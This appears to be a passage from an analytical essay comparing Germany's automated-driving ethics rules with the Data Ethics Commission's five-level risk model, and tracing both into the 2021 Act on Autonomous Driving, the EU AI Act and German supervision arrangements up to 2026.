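The first is a function that drives a car on the motorway without help from the person inside. Its decisions are algorithm-determined, since nobody approves each braking manoeuvre. The possible harm is death or injury, which no one can reverse, and a software error could affect every car of the same model. Even if a crash is very unlikely on any one journey, there are many journeys. This suggests at least Level 3, and therefore ex-ante approval, which the driving commission also required.

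An assessor could well choose Level 4 because people may die. The authority might then get a live interface to the system, which, depending on its design, could conflict with the driving commission's warning against total surveillance of traffic. An interface that reported faults across the fleet would raise fewer objections than one that showed where each car was. The Level 5 measures would also be useful. A partial ban could prohibit software that selects crash victims by age and still allow the rest of the driving function, which is close to what rule 9 does.

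The second case is a bank that uses software to help decide on consumer loans. If an employee makes the final decision but rarely departs from the software's score, the decision is probably algorithm-driven. An applicant who is wrongly refused can lose a home or a business, and the refusal may be discriminatory. But this harm is less severe than a death, and the applicant can try another bank, so Level 2 seems defensible. If most banks bought their scores from the same company, the applicant would have nowhere else to go, and the company's market power would be a reason for Level 3.

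The example also shows how a simple comparison with humans can hide worse treatment of one group. Suppose the bank's employees wrongly refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants, whatever their nationality, while the software wrongly refuses 5 per cent of creditworthy Germans and 15 per cent of creditworthy foreigners. If nine in ten creditworthy applicants are German, the software lowers the overall rate of wrong refusals from 10 to 6 per cent but raises the rate for foreigners from 10 to 15 per cent.

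This system would pass a test based only on the total. The Level 2 risk assessment would reveal the problem if the bank reported error rates by nationality. The driving commission's equal-risk condition would rule out the software if someone applied that condition to loans. In practice, the bank would struggle to measure those error rates, because rejected applicants have no chance to show that they would have repaid a loan.

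### Influence or resemblance

The Data Ethics Commission's summary gives no sign that its members built on the driving rules. Neither its account of criticality nor any of the 75 recommendations mentions the driving commission. The members did name models from data protection law. They wanted operators of critical systems to appoint a contact person, just as larger companies appoint a data protection officer, and they based the right to an explanation on the wording of the GDPR. Their risk assessment would cover the dangers that data protection law leaves out.

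The driving rules also contain nothing like the five levels, only one threshold that a system either passes or fails. The car industry's automation scale has levels, but they describe how much of the driving the machine does. They resemble the Opinion's distinction between algorithm-based, algorithm-driven and algorithm-determined decisions more than its scale of harm.

Several other sources offered the idea of grading software by risk, and the graded model more likely came from them. The lawyer Mario Martini, a member of the Data Ethics Commission, wrote a 2019 study for the consumer federation vzbv on controlling algorithmic decisions. The computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft had proposed sorting such systems into risk classes. Their classes are much closer in form to the five levels than anything in the driving rules, and Martini and the vzbv had direct access to the commission's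 discussions. The association Bitkom also pointed to Canada's own method for assessing the impact of algorithms, which it thought made finer distinctions.

The members may also have developed parts of the model independently. Hansen wrote in FIfF-Kommunikation that their shared use cases gave them a common basis for working out the recommendations. A group that compares a drinks machine with a credit check will soon notice that the same rules cannot suit both. The driving commission did not have to make such a comparison, because every system it considered could kill someone.

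The driving rules may still have influenced particular points, above all data control. For licensing, logging and accountability, "extended" means at most that the two sets of rules are similar, because these are the usual ways to control dangerous products. Germany had long licensed cars and held manufacturers liable before either commission met.

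## What German and EU lawmakers did with the two reports

The driving commission's advice had a short route into law because the ministry that requested it also drafts Germany's road traffic rules. Some of the commission's rules became German law within about four years, in shortened form. The Data Ethics Commission addressed its main proposal to the EU, where the German government needs the support of other member states and the European Parliament. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for AI systems by category of risk, broadly resembles the Opinion's five levels but lacks several of their measures.

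### The promise of 2017 and the Act of 2021

In its action plan of August 2017, the German government promised to work towards a law that would make three principles for unavoidable crashes binding on anyone who programs a driving computer: programmers must avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property, and nobody may classify people by personal features. The promise left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection of uninvolved people, although the government had mentioned both earlier in the plan, in its summary of the commission's report.

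The Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021 follows this shorter list closely. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, call it the first comprehensive national law on the subject. It covers level 4 vehicles in fixed operating areas and requires each vehicle to have a system for avoiding and reducing accidents. If harm is unavoidable and the options affect different legally protected interests, such as life and property, the system must consider the importance of those interests and put human life first. If every option endangers human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

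Some of the lesser-known driving rules also have counterparts in the Act. When a fault occurs, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, much as rule 19 requires. The Act also creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can approve certain manoeuvres remotely or switch the vehicle off. Owners must maintain and update their vehicles, and manufacturers must assess risks and detect hacking.

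The Act omits the commission's most disputed subject. It has no rule on whether a car may steer towards the smaller number of people, and it gives no special protection to people who did not help create the danger. It also does not make a positive balance of risks a condition for a permit. A manufacturer has to show that the vehicle has certain technical abilities, but not that it will cause less harm than human drivers.

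Kriebitz and colleagues think the Act clearly follows the commission's approach, especially in trying to prevent situations where a crash is unavoidable, but they find it less detailed than the commission's rules. The Act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone obeying the law may take the offence into account. The fuller wording of the commission's rule 9 would have helped. They think it plausible that lawmakers shared the Constitutional Court's objection to offsetting lives, but they want the state to say clearly whether the number of victims may count, and do not want companies to decide.

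Lütge sat on the driving commission, so this assessment is informed but not detached. He had said in 2017 that programming a car to reduce casualties was justifiable. Engineers can hardly be expected to know what the Act permits if a former commission member and his co-authors have to infer it from the commission's report and the court's rulings.

Before the vote, the lawyer Stefan Hessel told the Bundestag's transport committee that the bill to amend the Road Traffic Act was adequate for test operation but largely insufficient for private use (Hessel 2021, *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*). He wanted a much clearer clause on crashes, closer to the commission's rules and to what the technology can do. He also objected that the permit would depend partly on the manufacturer's own declaration, and called for independent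 certification.

The bill also departed from Rule 15 of the commission's report, which had given owners a choice about their data. It obliged owners to store thirteen kinds of data and hand them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. Hessel argued that this would make private owners responsible under the GDPR for technology they cannot influence, and that the bill contained nothing on the data of passers-by.

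Lawmakers also did not take up the accident agency that the commission had proposed in rule 8. The closest thing in the action plan was a promised public institution for debating dilemmas. The 2021 Act does not create an agency either, but it allows the Federal Motor Transport Authority to request vehicle data, particularly for accident research, and universities can receive anonymised data. Germany has federal offices that investigate aviation, rail and marine accidents, but apparently still none for road accidents. The Motor Transport Authority is a poor substitute because it also grants the permits, so it may have to investigate its own mistakes.

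### From two levels of risk to four

In February 2020, four months after the Opinion appeared, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI. The White Paper mentioned the German proposal for five levels among several national initiatives but suggested only two levels, with mandatory requirements for high-risk uses in high-risk sectors and no new ones for other uses.

The consumer federation vzbv began checking whether ten of the 75 recommendations had been implemented. Its *Evaluierung* (2020), published that April, rated five as hardly implemented, two as partly implemented and three as not implemented. The two partly implemented were the right to take one's data to another provider and the duty to document how a system works. The three not implemented were individual explanations for people affected by a decision, published risk assessments and a national centre of competence.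 Six months is too short for the EU to pass a law, so the ratings mainly measured what governments had announced.

Later in 2020 the German government replied to the White Paper. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel write in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* that the government wanted more than two levels, based on the potential for harm and the context of use. This supported the Opinion's basic design, but the government was less willing to support the duties that went with it. In its *Evaluierung* (2021), the vzbv found the reply as hesitant as the White Paper on binding transparency, and regretted that the government was not pressing for published risk assessments.

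The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021 and had four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, low and minimal. The vzbv welcomed the requirements for risk management and training data but thought the proposal fell well short of the Opinion. In its view, the bans were too narrow and the high-risk class omitted many uses that could cause people serious financial loss, such as "lie detectors" in insurance. It also complained that in many cases no independent body would check whether companies met the requirements. It attributed these shortcomings to what seemed to be strong business pressure on both Brussels and Berlin.

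Klaus Müller headed the vzbv when it published both reviews, so his organisation was assessing what had become of recommendations he had helped to adopt. The vzbv chose ten recommendations that matter to consumers, so its ratings do not show how lawmakers treated the other 65. But its descriptions of the missing measures are precise enough for readers to check against the legal texts.

### The AI Act and the five levels, measure by measure

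The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept the four classes.

| Level in the Opinion | Main measure in the Opinion | Closest measure in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None for most AI systems |
| 2 | Published risk assessment, labelling, disclosure to supervisors | Labelling of chatbots, deepfakes and some other uses |
| 3 | Approval by a public authority before use | Requirements before sale, which providers mostly check themselves |
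| 4 | Live interface for the supervisor | No live interface; logs, monitoring by the provider, reports of serious incidents |
| 5 | Complete or partial ban | List of prohibited practices |

The two schemes are most alike at the highest and lowest risk levels. In between, the AI Act relies much more on companies. The Opinion envisaged a public authority that could refuse approval, whereas the Act usually lets providers declare that their own systems comply, although an outside body must examine some biometric systems and products. The Act imposes no duties for most systems below the high-risk class. The online shop that changes its prices with demand, which the Data Ethics Commission put at Level 2, would not have to publish anything. Bitkom had called for roughly this outcome.

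Software that assesses people's creditworthiness, by contrast, is listed as high-risk in the AI Act, so a bank's scoring system can face stricter rules than the Data Ethics Commission proposed for Level 2. The rules differ because the commission wanted assessors to judge each system by the likelihood and severity of harm, while the EU wrote a list of uses. A company can look up its product in a list, which answers part of Bitkom's complaint that nobody could apply the five levels, but the list may omit a harmful use.

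Likelihood and severity matter again when the European Commission wants to extend the list. Heesen and colleagues counted ten criteria for extending it in the 2021 proposal, including how many people a system may harm, how dependent they are on its result and whether anyone can reverse that result. None compares the system with a human doing the same task. The final Act added a system's likely benefits to the criteria, including improvements in product safety. This addition leaves some room for the driving commission's argument that a machine may prevent more harm than it causes, but it does not make a positive balance of risks a condition.

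Parliament and member states also filled some of the gaps that the vzbv had criticised. Under the final Act, people can demand an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Public authorities and some companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system, though they do not have to publish the full assessment. Unlike the Opinion, the Act leaves out simple software that only follows rules written by people. It also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which were not yet an issue for the commission in 2019.

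It is hard to establish how much of this came from Germany. The White Paper mentioned the five levels, and the German government then asked for more than two classes. The European Commission moved from two to four, and one of its officials had sat on the Data Ethics Commission. The Opinion may therefore have had some influence, but many others also commented on the White Paper, and none of these facts shows why the European Commission changed its position.

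The resemblance alone proves little, because grading by risk was already common and lawmakers in Brussels could have arrived at a graded model without reading the Opinion. Heesen and colleagues write that the Data Ethics Commission itself followed Zweig and Krafft's risk classes. Car engineers also had a graded scheme in the standard ISO 26262, which sorts electronic systems in vehicles into four safety levels, with stricter requirements for developers at each higher level.

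### Why the AI Act hardly governs cars

The EU largely kept the driving rules and the five levels separate in the AI Act, even though a self-driving car depends on AI and can kill. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI from most of the Act when it is in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Those laws include the EU's regulations on type approval, the procedure by which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it.

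AI that serves as a safety component of a car can therefore count as high-risk without its maker having to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for such systems. The exemption covers only high-risk systems, so a voice assistant that only chats with passengers can still fall under the labelling rules.

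The Data Ethics Commission had also wanted sector laws beneath a general one, but the regulation it proposed would have applied to every sector from the start. Under the AI Act, the general requirements apply to cars only as far as vehicle rules incorporate them. This makes sense because type-approval authorities know vehicles, and manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two sets of rules. The drawback is that the EU's main law on AI contains little of what the EU requires of a self-driving car.

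At EU level, too, the driving commission's ideas appear most clearly in vehicle law. In August 2022, the European Commission issued Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the type approval of fully automated vehicles. Like the German Act, it prohibits weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also prohibits vehicles from prioritising their passengers' lives over those of people outside. The ban on weighting is worded so much like the German Act of the previous year that it was probably modelled on the Act, and so indirectly on the driving commission's work. The later commission played no part in this influence, since its Opinion does not address the subject.

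### Dates and supervisors in late 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, presented slides in September 2025 that give the original timetable. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Duties for the listed high-risk uses were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products a year later.

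In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed amendments in a package it called the digital omnibus. They would delay the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and until August 2028 for products. *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that further parts of the Act would apply from early August but that lawmakers had postponed important rules. Lawmakers thus postponed the high-risk duties, which are the part of the Act that most resembles the upper levels of the Opinion.

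Germany was also late in naming its supervisory authorities. The deadline for member states was 2 August 2025, as the government acknowledged in its bill (Deutscher Bundestag), but the Bundestag did not pass the bill until June 2026. The law came into force on 29 July. That day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was now the market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, as well as the single point of contact and the complaints office.

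The agency shares supervision with authorities that already oversee a sector, such as the financial regulator BaFin, and these keep their responsibilities, heise's *AI Act* reported when the cabinet approved the bill. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said the government was avoiding an "additional bloated authority". In a speech on the bill published by the Bundesregierung, the digital ministry described a new coordination and competence centre at the agency that would support the other authorities and ensure they all apply the Act in the same way.

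This is close to the national centre of competence that the Opinion proposed in recommendation 56. The vzbv found no plans for such a centre in 2020 or 2021. In its second review, it hoped that the government would equip the future market surveillance authority to do the job, and formally that has happened. The agency has more power than the Opinion intended for the centre, because it supervises companies itself as well as advising others. The Opinion is one possible source of this arrangement, but the AI Act also obliges every member state to name authorities and a central contact, and Germany had an obvious reason to coordinate its many existing regulators.

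The agency's president is Klaus Müller, who was a member of both commissions and joined the agency from the vzbv in 2022. In the press release, he called the AI Act "a milestone for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in Europe". He now leads the body that enforces the EU's answer to the Data Ethics Commission's proposals, but this does not show that either report shaped the law. He has to enforce the Act as it stands, without the general licensing or the live interfaces that that commission considered. He has some say in how much expertise the competence centre builds up and how actively it helps other authorities.

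Business associations mostly approved of the arrangement. The industry federation BDI welcomed the draft law's plan for an independent chamber at the agency to supervise uses that are sensitive for fundamental rights, and preferred this to supervision by the data protection authorities. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* calls the agency's central role pragmatic but warns of a patchwork if the 16 federal states apply the Act differently to AI in their own public bodies. The Data Ethics Commission had considered software in public authorities particularly sensitive, so uneven supervision there would be a serious weakness.
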